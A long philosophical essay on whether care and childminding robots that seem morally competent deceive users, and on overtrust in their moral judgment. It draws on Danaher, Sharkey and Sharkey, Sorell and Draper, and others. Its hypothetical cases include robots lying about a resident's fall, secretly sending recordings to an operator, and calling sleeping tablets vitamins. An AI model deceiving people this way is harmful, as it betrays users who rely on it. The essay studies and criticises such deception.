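# Robots That Seem to Be Moral Agents: Deception, Misplaced Trust and Harm

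## What it means for a robot to seem moral

A robot is a machine with a body that senses its surroundings, computes, and acts on those surroundings. Some robots speak and behave as if they understood right and wrong. Philosophers, psychologists and engineers disagree about whether such a robot deceives its users, how much any deception would matter, and what harm follows when people trust its moral judgment too much. The same questions arise for chatbots, which hold conversations but have no body, and much of the recent evidence comes from them.

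Suppose a care-home resident has a minor fall and asks a robot not to tell her daughter. The robot replies that it understands she would hate to cause worry, that the decision is hers, and that it will respect her wishes. She can be sure that the robot registered her request and produced a fitting reply. After a few weeks, she can also reasonably expect similar replies to similar requests. But she has no grounds yet for thinking that the robot understands why her wishes matter, or that its answer would change if she asked it to hide a second fall and a bad headache.

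Inferences of this kind are unreliable even about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) calls it reckless to credit someone with a virtue after one good act, or even a series of similar acts, especially without knowing the person's reasons. The resident knows less about the robot than she would about a new nurse. The robot's considerate sentence could come from a stored script, or from a program that imitates how considerate people talk.

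### Moral agents and practical wisdom

A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and bear responsibility for what it does. Gudmunsen (2023) explains both conditions in *Artificial Moral Agency*. Moral reasons typically concern the interests of others. A man who helps his neighbour out of concern acts for a moral reason, but one who gives the same help only to stop the neighbour pestering him does not. Responsibility requires control over the act and awareness of its relevant consequences. Competent adults are the standard example of moral agents.

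Whether a moral agent must be conscious is in dispute. Gudmunsen argues that it need not be. Sharkey (2017) reports in *Can we program or train robots to be good?* that the philosopher Peter Asaro requires consciousness, self-awareness and the ability to feel pain or fear death before a robot counts as fully autonomous morally. Sharkey nonetheless found general agreement that robots at the time were not full moral agents. Gudmunsen reached the same conclusion about artificial systems for a different reason, which is that they take their moral verdicts from human designers, supervisors or texts, and so lack the autonomy that responsibility requires.

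"Artificial moral agent" is a looser term, commonly used for any machine built to make moral decisions, whether or not it is a moral agent in the full sense. Gudmunsen, however, reserves it for machines that are full moral agents.

Practical wisdom is Aristotle's term for the trained judgment that finds the right act in a particular, often new, situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it by comparing a virtuous adult with a nice child. Both mean well, but the child is more likely to mess things up because he or she doesn't know what really benefits people or how to bring it about. The adult sees which features of a situation matter morally and which matter most. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics*, Aristotle held that nobody gets this ability from general rules alone, because it takes practice in particular cases. A rule such as "respect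 residents' wishes" is enough for the minor fall, but seeing that the headache changes things takes practical wisdom.

In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, the roboticist Matthias Scheutz describes a harder case. A largely immobile patient wakes in excruciating pain and asks her care robot for medication. The robot has been told to consult a remote supervisor before giving any drug, but the wireless connection is down. The drug would be harmless, so the robot must either let her suffer needlessly or break a rule that exists for good reason. Scheutz suggests that a human carer would be influenced by the severity of the pain, empathy, and whether she could justify the breach to the supervisor afterwards. He doubts that simple rules or a calculation of harms and benefits could replace this kind of judgment, partly because nobody has the numbers that the calculation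 needs. The patient can't tell from a robot's considerate manner how it would handle this situation.

### Moor's four types of ethical agent

Several kinds of machine could fall between a toaster and a person, and the philosopher James Moor gives the best-known classification of them in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). He counts software as well as hardware as robots.

An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have good or bad effects on people, intended or not. Moor's examples are a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time, and the robot camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the exploitation of children as riders. An implicit ethical agent has moral considerations, usually about safety or security, built into its design. Examples are a cash machine that pays out the right amount and limits daily withdrawals, and a cockpit alarm that sounds when the ground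 is near. An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information in a variety of situations and reach a reasonable decision when principles conflict. Moor had to use fictional and imagined examples for this type, namely Isaac Asimov's robots with their three laws and a machine that distributes aid after a hurricane. A full ethical agent makes such judgments and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (having thoughts that are about something). Normal adult humans are the prime example.

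The care robot talks like an explicit ethical agent, but it may well be an implicit one, with a list of topics on which its designers made it defer to the resident. The difference shows up when something happens that the designers did not foresee. Scheutz imagines a robot vacuum cleaner that starts moving while a cat is sitting on it. The cat leaps off and sprains its ankle, and none of the robot's built-in precautions applies.

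Observing a machine does not always reveal its type. In an earlier version of the typology, Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allowed that an explicit agent might only "act as if it had" general principles, and that it may differ from an implicit agent only in degree. His preferred test was to ask the machine to justify its decisions and compare its answers with those of good human decision-makers. This test is less useful now that chatbots produce fluent justifications on request, since these need not describe whatever produced the decision. The typology remains in use, and Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses its value for regulation in light of the European Union's AI Act.

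### The cues that make a robot seem competent

Moor sorts machines by what they can do, while the psychologist Bertram Malle and Scheutz start with how people see them. In *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (2015), they break moral competence into five elements and ask what would lead people to ascribe each to a robot. They leave open what "true" moral competence is and list what ordinary people expect of one another.

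| Element | What leads people to ascribe it to a robot |
|---|---|
| A system of norms | Its behaviour fits the norms of the setting, adjusts to new ones, and gives priority to different norms in different contexts |
| A moral vocabulary | It uses words for norms, for violations and for responses such as blame and forgiveness |
| Moral cognition and affect | It picks out violations, separates deliberate from accidental ones, and expresses disapproval with fitting intensity |
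| Moral decision and action | It gathers information, weighs values, settles on a course that it can revise, and changes its behaviour after blame |
| Moral communication | It voices moral judgments at suitable moments, justifies its deliberate violations and explains its accidental ones |

One of their examples shows how a judgment can depend on small details. Sharon takes a T-shirt out of a shop without paying, and about three quarters of people judge the act intentional. Learning that she was homeless and needed a shirt removes the remaining doubt. If people instead learn that she forgot to take it off in the fitting room, they tend to judge the act unintentional. A robot that adjusted its judgment to each of these facts would look like a competent judge. But a robot that correctly blamed a man for hitting a child could still upset listeners if it spoke in a flat voice, because people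 expect blame to come with some outrage.

Malle and Scheutz predict that people will treat a robot as a moral agent, with obligations, some rights and liability to blame, once they perceive that it has a system of norms and at least one of the other four elements. The care robot meets this low standard in a single reply, by using suitable moral words to invoke the resident's right to decide. But good moral talk is weak evidence of good moral action, because the framework allows a machine to have the capacity for moral judgment without the capacity for moral decision. Young children, for example, detect many violations of norms but still struggle to build norms into their own plans.

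The two researchers argue that people recognise caring by what someone does, such as attending, helping and giving priority. If a robot's actions clearly reveal care, they argue, those actions will count for more than the internal structure behind them. Many philosophers would be less generous to robots on this point. Critics reply that a machine can show the signs of caring without having the capacity to care, which the philosopher John Danaher calls superficial state deception.

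### Lower than what?

Writers who call a robot's moral competence low may mean any of three things. They may mean that it is lower than it appears, which is what matters for deception. They may mean that it is lower than an ordinary person's, which bears on whether a care home should let the robot do work that staff now do. Or they may mean that it is lower than that of the person who defers to the robot, in which case deferring makes that person's decisions worse.

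Whether people do better by following a robot's moral advice depends on their own judgment as well as the robot's. A robot that judges slightly better than the average adult may still seem far wiser than it is, and an experienced nurse who follows its advice may do worse than she would alone. But a resident with advanced dementia could do better by following a robot whose judgment is worse than most adults'.

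### Trust, reliance and overtrust

Trusting something differs from relying on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust takes the distinction from the philosopher Annette Baier, who held that misplaced trust can end in betrayal, whereas misplaced reliance ends in disappointment. A resident relies on the robot's medication timer. If she tells the robot a secret because she thinks it is discreet and well disposed towards her, she shows what psychologists call moral trust, which is trust in another's honesty, ethics and goodwill. According to the encyclopedia, most philosophers would accept talk of trusting robots only if such trust shares important features with trust between people. A person can feel betrayed by a machine, although it is doubtful that a machine without goodwill can betray anyone.

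Overtrust means relying on a machine more than its actual competence justifies. Early research on it dealt mainly with autopilots and factory automation. *Overtrust in the Robotic Age* (Wagner, Borenstein and Howard, 2018) extends the concern to children, parents and other caregivers who might overtrust healthcare robots. *Overtrusting robots* (Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, 2021) still found no shared framework for the problem. Even without one, a small model shows when deferring to a machine does harm.

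Suppose a person deciding alone has a chance h of judging a moral question correctly, while a machine has a chance m, which the person believes to be p. If she wants the right answer and knows h, she defers to the machine when p > h. Over N decisions, deferring adds N × (h − m) wrong ones on average, so it does harm when p > h > m.

Suppose a carer judges correctly 80% of the time (h = 0.80) and a robot 70% of the time (m = 0.70). She believes the robot is right 90% of the time (p = 0.90), so she defers to it. Over 1,000 decisions, she would have made 200 mistakes alone, but by deferring she makes 300. She defers because she overestimates the robot, but the number of extra mistakes depends on the gap between h and m, not on the size of her overestimate (20 percentage points). If the robot had been right 85% of the time, she would still have overestimated it, but deferring would have spared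 her 50 mistakes.

The opposite error, underrating the robot, does just as much harm. If h is 0.70 and m is 0.80, but the carer puts p at 0.60, she refuses the robot's advice and makes 100 more mistakes per 1,000 decisions than if she had followed it. People can also misjudge themselves. A resident who is right 80% of the time, but has lost confidence and thinks the figure is 65%, will defer to a robot that she correctly rates at 70%, and will make more mistakes as a result.

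A single value of m doesn't show whether the robot is worse at some kinds of decision than others. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 900 of 1,000 decisions are routine and 100 are unusual. The robot gets 95% of the routine ones and 40% of the unusual ones right, while the carer gets 85% and 80%. If she always defers to the robot, 895 decisions are right, compared with 845 if she makes them all herself, so the robot looks like the better judge. But it makes 40 more mistakes than she would on the unusual cases, where practical wisdom matters most. She would do best to follow the robot on routine matters and decide the rest herself, for 935 right decisions, but she can do this only if she can tell which cases are which. A good record on routine matters will tend to raise p for all cases, including the unusual ones.

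The model also requires an agreed standard of right answers, which people often lack in ethics, so p is hard to set. Gudmunsen cites the philosopher Sarah McGrath's argument that it is very difficult to identify a person whose moral judgment is better than one's own, and identifying such a machine is hardly easier. Counting right answers also doesn't measure understanding. In an example from the philosopher Alison Hills, Eleanor concludes that eating meat is wrong purely because a reliable friend tells her so. Even if the friend is right, many philosophers find this unsatisfactory, since Eleanor may not see why it is wrong or what else follows from it. And a better judge does not always have the right to decide. Moor observes that even if a robot could competently choose a woman's next meal, she would still be justified in preferring to choose for herself.

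### What chatbots can and cannot show about robots

Evidence on chatbots is relevant to robots because many of the cues in the table are verbal. Moral vocabulary, justification and tactful criticism can make a machine seem moral in text as well as in speech, and a talking robot may run on the same kind of language model as a chatbot. If people overrate a chatbot's moral judgment based on what it writes, they have reason to be wary when a robot with a face says similar things.

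The transfer is weaker where the robot must perceive and act. Malle and Scheutz expect a machine to have more difficulty picking out the relevant event in a visual scene than in a sentence, though the setting may be easier to recognise. A person who writes out a moral problem for a chatbot has already chosen which facts to include, which is part of practical wisdom. In the care home, the robot has to detect for itself that the resident has fallen a second time, connect the fall with the resident's headache and respond in time. Physical presence may also raise or lower people's trust in a machine, and a robot can injure someone by moving at the wrong moment, however well it talks about morality.

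## Philosophical argument: whether a robot that seems moral deceives

Suppose a care robot tells a resident that it understands her wish to keep her fall private. If the robot understands nothing, its statement is false, and she may well believe it. Deceiving someone requires at least causing a false belief. Philosophers disagree about whether deception also requires someone to intend that belief, and about how to establish that a robot lacks the understanding it seems to have. Whether such deception is wrong is a separate question.

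### Must anyone intend the false belief?

*Second thoughts about privacy, safety and deception* (Sorell and Draper, 2017) takes the stricter view of what counts as deception. According to *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2020), Sorell and Draper hold that deception occurs only when someone intentionally creates a false belief. They also require that people believe the robot is a real human or animal.

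These are separate conditions. A company might want customers to believe that its robot cares about them without wanting anyone to mistake it for a person. It would then intend them to hold a false belief, but Sorell and Draper would not count this as deception. Their strict definition excludes most of the cases that matter here, because the care-home resident knows she is talking to a robot and is more likely to be mistaken about what it can understand.

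Other definitions differ on whether deception must be intended. The philosopher Thomas Carson holds that it must be and that, unlike lying, it must also succeed. Sissela Bok requires intention only for lying. In her view, a tired or misinformed person who passes on a falsehood he believes is not lying, but he may still deceive his listener. Sharkey and Sharkey agree with Bok and start from the person who holds the false belief. They hold that a robot deceives someone if its appearance and programmed behaviour lead her to think that it is sentient, cares about her or understands her, whatever its designers intended. They defend this view with comparisons from nature and dementia care, some of which are stronger than others.

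In mimicry, a butterfly that birds could safely eat has the markings of a species that they avoid. The butterfly intends nothing, yet biologists readily call this deception. The markings spread because they fooled birds, and this history of success partly takes the place of an intention. A robot's soothing phrases have a similar history if a company tries out several versions and keeps whichever makes customers trust the robot most, even if nobody there ever thinks about false beliefs. A friendly sentence that a programmer writes without ever checking how people take it has no such history. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, builds this feature into its definition, under which a signal is deceptive if it systematically induces false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the signaller's favour. This definition requires no intention, but it excludes errors from which the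 signaller gains nothing.

Doll therapy gives people with dementia ordinary baby dolls, which can prompt memories and conversation. Manufacturers designed the dolls as toys, but many residents come to believe that theirs is a real baby. They try to feed it, and some give up their own bed for it. Sharkey and Sharkey treat this as deception without intention. But a nurse who gives a resident a doll, after seeing other residents treat theirs as babies, knows what is likely to happen. The case therefore shows that deception can occur without the maker intending a false belief, but not that it can occur when nobody foresees one.

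The best-known case is Paro, a furry robot seal that care homes use to comfort older people. Sorell and Draper see no deception in it, because it can give comfort without anyone intending people to believe it is a real seal. Sharkey and Sharkey agree that the manufacturer had no such intention, but reply that Paro still gives some people the illusion of a sentient creature. One professional interviewed for *Ethical concerns with the use of intelligent assistive technology* had even seen older people with dementia mistake robots shaped like pets or babies for real ones.

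Staff differ in how far they correct such beliefs. Quartz's *robots could save the world from its aging problem* reports that some care providers explain that Paro is a robot, while others just say "this is Paro". The care workers in *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings* often went along with residents and talked about the robots as if they were real animals. These workers knowingly sustain a false belief, even if the manufacturer never intended one. Sorell and Draper are right that Paro can work without deceiving anyone, but their point doesn't establish how often it does so in practice.

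An account of deception that considers only the person with the false belief has a problem too, because it counts too much as deception. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* describes "emergent" anthropomorphism, in which people ascribe human traits to machines that nobody designed to seem human. On such an account, a plain robot vacuum cleaner deceives the owner who thinks it is sulking, and a coat on a hook deceives anyone who takes it for a burglar. The account also needs to connect the false belief to someone who knew, or should have known, what others would believe.

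Foresight could provide that connection. *Designing Ethical Social Robots* calls deception intentional when the deceiver knows that some feature will raise false expectations, and unintentional when those expectations are unforeseen. But the philosopher Andreas Matthias, whom Sharkey and Sharkey cite, says that the deception in a machine's "I love you" can be foreseen but not intended. Both descriptions could apply to the same designer, so part of the dispute is about the word "intend". The maker of a talking care robot would struggle to claim today that it never expected users to think the robot understands.

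*Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) defines deception as a deliberate act, yet also calls humanlike design deceptive whether or not anyone intended it to be. Its scale of what a machine claims about itself is more useful. A machine at level 0 makes no humanlike claims. At level 1 it has humanlike features but keeps reminding people that it is a machine. At level 2 it says "I" and alludes to aims of its own, without correcting anyone who takes this at face value. At level 3, the top level, it claims emotions, beliefs or a lasting self, and might also claim morality or empathy. A care robot that says it understands and respects the resident's wishes is therefore at or near level 3, even if it doesn't look human.

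Researchers who study deceptive software have tried to define deception without referring to mental states such as beliefs or intentions. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) counts an algorithm as deceptive if it causes someone to accept a false proposition while not itself operating as though that proposition were true. "Accepting" a proposition means acting as though it were true. Under this definition, whether a robot deceives depends partly on its inner workings.

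### Danaher's definition and his three kinds of deception

Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, thinks that the usual philosophical definitions suit robots badly, because whether a robot has beliefs and intentions is one of the very things about which critics say it deceives. His own definition has three parts. A robot deceives when

- it uses a signal, such as a statement, a gesture or a facial expression,
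- in a way that violates the expectations people normally attach to that signal, most often because it is false or misleading, and
- this serves some ulterior end, which may be the robot's own or a third party's.

He adapts this from the philosophers Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell, who discussed only speech. In one of their examples, a friend asks what you thought of her poem, and you reply that she must have put a lot of work into it. Isaac and Bridewell don't count this evasive reply as deception, because it stays within what people expect of polite conversation.

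The third part is a compromise on intention. There must be a purpose behind the signal, but it can be the manufacturer's. Danaher compares this to the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Roxane falls in love with Christian because of letters that Cyrano secretly wrote for him. A robot's user, like Roxane, should ask whose motives the words serve. Read literally, the definition also doesn't require the signal to fool anyone, so a robot could deceive a person who saw through it, which Carson would call a failed attempt at deception.

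Danaher then divides robotic deception by what the signal is about.

| Kind | What the robot misrepresents | An example he discusses | A care-home version |
|---|---|---|---|
| External state | Something in the world outside the robot | A diagnostic robot misleads a patient about her health to tempt her into unnecessary treatment | The robot tells the daughter that her mother has not fallen |
| Superficial state | A capacity or inner state that it lacks | A robot appears to look at someone but cannot see | The robot says that it understands the resident's worry, but it does not |
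| Hidden state | A capacity or inner state that it has | A robot turns its eyes away while a concealed camera keeps recording | The robot promises to be discreet while sending recordings to its operator |

Danaher regards the hidden kind of deception as the most serious, and researchers have since asked lay people to rate all three kinds. A robot that seems to understand right and wrong, but doesn't, is an example of the kind in the middle row. Danaher argues that most such cases are not deception.

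### Why Danaher thinks behaviour is enough

His argument depends on ethical behaviourism, and it runs roughly as follows.

1. Nobody can observe another being's mental states directly. Danaher's partner can judge whether he loves her only from what he says and does.
2. No other evidence outweighs behaviour that is consistent and complete. Being made of flesh does not settle the matter, because if a robot's whimpering fits everything else it does, only loyalty to biology would make us heed a dog's whimper and ignore the robot's. Having a normal brain does not settle it either. Some people with hydrocephalus lack much of the usual brain tissue, and nobody dismisses their feelings for that reason.
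3. When we are unsure to whom we owe duties, it is safer to include too many beings than too few.
4. For ethical purposes, then, consistent and complete behaviour is sufficient warrant for ascribing a capacity to a robot.
5. A signal is therefore not deceptive merely because it comes from a robot. It is deceptive only if it conflicts with the robot's other signals.

The argument concerns what people are justified in believing and leaves open what mental states ultimately are. A robot's appearance can still mislead, since painted eyes are not evidence that it can see. Danaher would check whether the robot can describe what a person looks like, talk about the colours they are wearing and follow them around the room with its gaze. This is the test of completeness, which concerns how rich the range of behaviour is. The test of consistency concerns whether the behaviour fits together. A robot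 that shows affection on some days and acts against its user's interests on others fails this second test and may be a false friend. A robot that shows some affection, but does not do everything a human friend would, merely has a limited or unsophisticated version of the capacity.

The third step causes trouble when the capacity in question is moral judgment. Danaher developed ethical behaviourism to decide which beings deserve moral consideration. For that purpose, it is arguably safer to be generous, since wrongly excluding a being that can suffer would be terrible. But if we wrongly credit a robot with the judgment to look after a child, the child may be harmed. Caution here means demanding more evidence before we credit a robot with moral judgment.

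The second step is also open to challenge. Smids (2020), in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, argues that anyone inferring a robot's moral status should also consider how its designers made it and what they intended. Anyone inferring its competence should do the same, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose half of all applicants for a childminding job are competent, meaning that they can reliably recognise household dangers. Of the competent applicants, 90% talk well about safety, compared with 30% of the others. An applicant who talks well then has a 75% chance of being competent. Now suppose half of all childminding robots are competent, but a language model lets 90% of the competent ones and 85% of the others talk well about safety. A robot that talks well then has about a 51% chance of being competent, barely higher than the 50% chance before it spoke.

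Danaher could reply that talk is only a small sample of a robot's behaviour, and that his completeness test demands far more. This is a good reply, since watching robots deal with real hazards would soon show which ones are competent. But a parent who hears the robot talk can't judge how little its talk proves without knowing something about how engineers built it.

### Musiał's objection

*Criticizing Danaher's Approach to Superficial State Deception* (Musiał, 2023) goes further and argues that ethical behaviourism leaves no room for superficial state deception. Musiał first restates the view as the principle that if a robot's behaviour is roughly as complete and consistent as behaviour we accept as genuine in someone else, we must either accept the robot's as genuine too or reconsider the other case. He then argues that behaviour alone is not enough to apply this principle, because it does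 not show which actions matter or how close the match must be.

Musiał's examples are about love. In the first, B shows A every sign of love that their culture recognises, and even brain scans and lie detectors indicate love, but B does not want to marry A. A concludes that B's love is not genuine. In the second, B marries A and afterwards behaves much less lovingly, yet A now believes that the love is genuine. In the third, A leaves B over the refusal to marry, and B then treats C in exactly the same way. C has no doubt that it is love. Musiał infers that people can give one action more weight than many others, and can judge identical behaviour to be genuine or deceptive. People reach these verdicts by explaining the behaviour, so he says they should compare the explanations.

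Musiał's examples do not show quite as much as he needs. In the first one, most readers will probably think that A is wrong, given how much evidence A ignores. People can disagree about what behaviour means even if a careful observer could find out. Musiał accepts that perhaps only one interpretation is correct, but insists that an observer still has to infer it.

The two are closer on this point than they seem. As Musiał recounts, Danaher answered earlier critics in 2021 by allowing inference to the best explanation alongside analogy. He also conceded to the philosopher Sven Nyholm that what goes on inside a robot matters, but maintained that behaviour is ultimately the only evidence of it. They still disagree mainly about whether other evidence, such as a robot's design history, should count in its own right.

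Musiał's revised principle compares the best explanation of the robot's behaviour with the best explanation of behaviour that we consider genuine, using all the relevant evidence. But he lets people use whatever explanation they find most plausible, and he acknowledges that the principle gives no firm verdict by itself. A resident who is convinced that the robot cares about her could apply the principle and find no deception. The principle would be more useful if it included a standard for good explanations, for instance that they should predict what the robot will do in a new situation.

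### Can appearance replace the question?

In *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2009) proposes judging a robot's moral agency by how it appears rather than by what goes on inside it. He points out that we can't verify consciousness or free choice even in other people. A court cannot inspect a defendant's free will, so it relies on how he appears and on a reconstruction of the crime. Similarly, a robot that appears to be a moral agent has "virtual" moral agency, and people may hold it virtually responsible to the extent that it appears so. Coeckelbergh thought that the robots of the time did not appear to be moral agents, and that people should therefore blame the users and designers when something went wrong. His observation about how robots appear is less secure today because chatbots can discuss right and wrong fluently.

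He adds that some ways of perceiving an agent are more adequate than others, but it is hard to see what makes them so. If it is further appearances, his view comes close to Danaher's, and if it is facts behind the appearances, he again faces the question he wanted to drop. Courts also look for the facts behind appearances, for example by hearing psychiatric evidence or asking whether somebody coached a witness.

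In *Are emotional robots deceptive?*, Coeckelbergh divides the charge of deception into three claims: that emotional robots intend to deceive, that their emotions are unreal, and that they pretend to be a kind of thing they are not. He answers the first claim by saying that robots without consciousness have no intentions and that designers usually just want people to communicate naturally with the robot. He answers the second by observing that people happily respond to artificial characters in films and games. In response to the third, he argues that the same robot appears as a machine in the laboratory and as a companion at home, and that neither appearance is obviously the true one. He suggests asking whether a robot's emotional responses suit the social setting instead of whether they are authentic. But for now, he advises designers who want people to trust their robots to avoid provoking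 the charge of deception.

His point about the two appearances is much more persuasive for companionship than for competence. Whether a robot is "really" a companion may well depend on the context in which someone meets it. But that context doesn't change whether the robot can tell that a bad headache after a second fall needs a doctor, and the resident could die if she misjudges the robot's ability.

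Damiano and Dumouchel (2018), in *Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution*, also reject the charge of deception. Their main opponent is Sherry Turkle, who studies how people relate to technology and regards social robots as a form of cheating because the robots convince users that affection is mutual. *How to feel about emotionalized artificial intelligence?* sets out a similar argument, though its author doubts that it works. According to this argument, an affective relationship requires believing that the other side has emotions, but AI systems have none, so anyone in such a relationship with an AI system must be deluded.

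Damiano and Dumouchel in effect deny the first premise. They treat anthropomorphism as a basic mechanism through which people coordinate with whatever responds to them. Emotional cues trigger it immediately, without any theory about the other's mind, so it requires no false belief. They cite research in which users, from children to the elderly, described social robots as neither alive nor not alive. Airenti (2018), in *The Development of Anthropomorphism in Interaction*, reaches a similar view from developmental psychology. Adults sometimes anthropomorphise things they know have no mental states, which would be puzzling if anthropomorphism were a belief.

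People's responses to a robot can be involuntary even when they believe nothing false about it. In *The Parasitic Nature of Social AI*, Sætra calls it "partial deception" when people know that they are dealing with a machine but still begin to care for it or hesitate to hurt it. The term is questionable, since these people may believe nothing false. But he is right that they are often unaware of the effect, and people can hardly consent to an effect they are unaware of.

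These arguments about feeling do not apply to reliance. A father can smile back at a robot without believing anything in particular about it, but he can't responsibly leave his daughter alone with it unless he expects it to keep her safe, and that expectation is either true or false.

### The scissors and the toaster

Sharkey and Sharkey give an example of this kind of expectation. They doubt that a robot minding a child could distinguish between a child picking up scissors for a craft project and one poking scissors into a toaster. Suppose the robot talks very well about safety. For weeks it has discussed household dangers with a girl's father, explained why metal near electricity is dangerous, and reminded the girl to carry scissors with the points down. One afternoon, while the father is working in the next room, the girl stops cutting paper and pushes the scissors into the toaster. The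 robot mistakes this for part of her project and compliments her on it.

The father always knew it was a robot, but he also believed it would recognise a danger like this one. Had it deceived him before she went near the toaster?

Sorell and Draper would have to say no, since he never took it for a living thing. If we drop that requirement and keep only intention, the answer depends on what the maker intended. A company that advertised the robot as a childminder, knowing that it could not recognise such hazards, would have intended his false belief. A company that sincerely expected it to cope would have made a bad mistake but would not have deceived him. For Sharkey and Sharkey, the robot deceived him as soon as its talk led him to think that it understood danger, whatever the company expected.

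Under the definition in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, whether the robot deceives the girl's father depends on the state of its software, which he cannot determine from the next room. Suppose the program registers that it cannot classify what the girl is doing, but the robot keeps reassuring him. The robot is not operating as though it were competent, so it counts as deceptive. If the program instead confidently classifies the scene as a craft project, the robot is operating as though it were competent, so it has misled him without deceiving him.

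Musiał's principle requires us to explain the robot's good advice. When a human babysitter explains the danger of toasters, the best explanation is usually that she understands it. The robot's advice may have come from a language model with no link to the system that recognises objects and actions. In that case, its talk was superficially deceptive from the first day. An engineer could have said so well before the accident, but the father had no access to the evidence he needed.

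The accounts that set inner states aside are less useful to him. Coeckelbergh would ask whether the robot appeared to be a responsible agent and, if it didn't, would consider the responsibility of the designers and the user. That helps with assigning blame afterwards. On Damiano and Dumouchel's view, as Danaher describes it, the truth of an emotional cue depends on how well it helps the parties coordinate. The robot's friendly cues helped it coordinate with the girl while she was cutting paper but not at the toaster, and a parent needs to know beforehand where they will stop helping.

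All three parts of Danaher's definition seem to fit the case. The robot gives a signal by talking about safety, people expect someone who talks like that to act accordingly, and the maker profits when parents trust its product. Ethical behaviourism complicates this because the failure is itself evidence that the robot's behaviour is incomplete, since it cannot handle a whole class of hazards, or inconsistent, since its actions do not match its advice. The implications for the weeks before the failure depend on how one reads Danaher.

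He writes that a signal is deceptive only if it is inconsistent with other signals "for which we acquire evidence". Taken strictly, this means that the robot's reassurances did not deceive the father that morning, because he had no conflicting evidence yet, but became deceptive in the afternoon. This is odd, since the reassurances had not changed. A more sensible reading is that consistency covers everything the robot would do, whether or not anyone has seen it yet. On that reading, the reassurances were deceptive from the start, and the accident revealed it. Danaher's remarks on painted eyes support this reading, because such eyes are blind whether or not anyone has checked.

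He could accept this with little change to his position. He could still reject Turkle's complaint about simulated feeling, because whether a robot would stop a child is a question about behaviour and involves no hidden experience. But he would have to admit that superficial state deception about competence is real and may be common. He could add that the father was hasty, since weeks of good conversation cover very little of what a childminder has to do. Even if the father was hasty, he could still have been deceived.

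However, a single failure does not settle whether the father's belief was false, since even an excellent babysitter who understands the danger of toasters can look away at the wrong moment. Testers would need to repeat the scene with a dummy in place of the girl and vary the details, for example by using a fork, or a knitting needle and a wall socket. If the robot intervened in 999 trials out of 1,000, the father was roughly right about it and very unlucky. If it intervened only when the object was a pair of scissors and the toaster was in plain view, he had been wrong about it from the start.

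## Philosophical argument: when the deception is wrong and who answers for it

Some deceptions are harmless or kind. Sissela Bok's examples include placebos, white lies and the comforting lies that people once commonly told the dying. So even if the care robot deceives the resident by saying it understands her, it may not wrong her. Philosophers disagree about what would make the deception wrong: her loss of contact with reality, the motives behind it, the harm it does, or the lack of a good enough reason for it.

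### A duty to see the world as it is

Sony advertised its robot dog AIBO as "a true companion with real emotions and instincts". Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, accepts that lonely older people might enjoy such a machine and even come to love it, but denies that this would improve their lives. A real dog can share an afternoon with its owner because it has experiences too, and a robot has none. Sparrow thinks love is valuable only when it has a suitable object. He also thinks people can love a robot as they would a pet only if they believe, at least subconsciously, that it loves them back. This belief is false, and people have a duty to themselves to see the world accurately.

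He supports this with a version of the "experience machine" thought experiment. A family connects its bedridden grandparents to a virtual reality so convincing that they are overjoyed, believing they are going to balls and skiing downhill, while they lie in a drab nursing-home room and see hardly anyone. Sparrow expects few people to find this acceptable, even if the grandparents learned the truth and chose to stay connected. If he is right, happiness based on an illusion is worth less than it seems to the person feeling it.

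Sparrow's view of such self-deception is milder than the one Sharkey and Sharkey attribute to him, that it is inherently wrong. He calls the duty "weak" and allows that some self-deception is useful, since people who overrate their abilities do better at certain tasks. He considers an owner who dotes on her robot foolish rather than unethical. He reserves his moral criticism for people who design the robot, sell it or give it to her while intending or foreseeing that she will be deluded.

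Dementia is the hardest case for Sparrow. A woman with advanced dementia might cry every evening until a nurse hands her a robot seal, which she believes is alive. She can't see the world accurately, so she can hardly have a duty to do so, and correcting her would take away her comfort without helping her understand. Sparrow could say that the nurse wrongs her, but he would have to explain what she loses. He is more convincing when he complains that societies buy robots for lonely people instead of giving them company, but that is an objection to neglect and would apply equally if societies bought them televisions.

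The commercial side of his argument still applies. The company Tombot wants its robot dog Jennie to be the first to win approval from the US Food and Drug Administration, according to UnHerd's *Robo dogs are man's best fiend* (2026), an opinion piece whose author calls the robot dog an impostor.

### Whose interests the deception serves

According to Sharkey and Sharkey, Sorell and Draper hold that deceiving someone with a robot is wrong only when the deceiver wants to manipulate someone into doing something that serves the deceiver's interests. This explains why the nurse with the seal seems so different from a swindler, although both sustain a false belief. It also fits Sorell and Draper's concern for users' autonomy, by which they mean the capacity to live by one's own choices. If a company programs a robot to talk about loyalty just before recommending a paid upgrade, the company is using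 the resident's choices for its own ends.

But people can also override someone's choices for her own good. Suppose staff program a robot to tell a mentally sharp resident that her sleeping tablets are vitamins, because they believe she needs the rest. They pass the test because they gain nothing from the lie. But anyone concerned about autonomy should condemn it, because she would have refused the tablets and the staff took that decision away from her.

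The test also clears the sincere manufacturer of the childminding robot that complimented a girl as she pushed scissors into a toaster. Sorell and Draper could reasonably call that company negligent instead, but a test of motives would then cover only part of what can go wrong when people overrate a robot.

### Harm to people and society

Sharkey and Sharkey would judge a deception by its likely effects on individuals and society, regardless of intent. By this standard, the robot seal is acceptable if it relieves distress, and a stage robot is acceptable if the audience enjoys working out the trick. A childminding robot is unacceptable if its talk leads parents to rely on it for things it can't do. The standard is also practical, because a regulator can investigate a robot's probable effects before it goes on sale without establishing what its designers intended.

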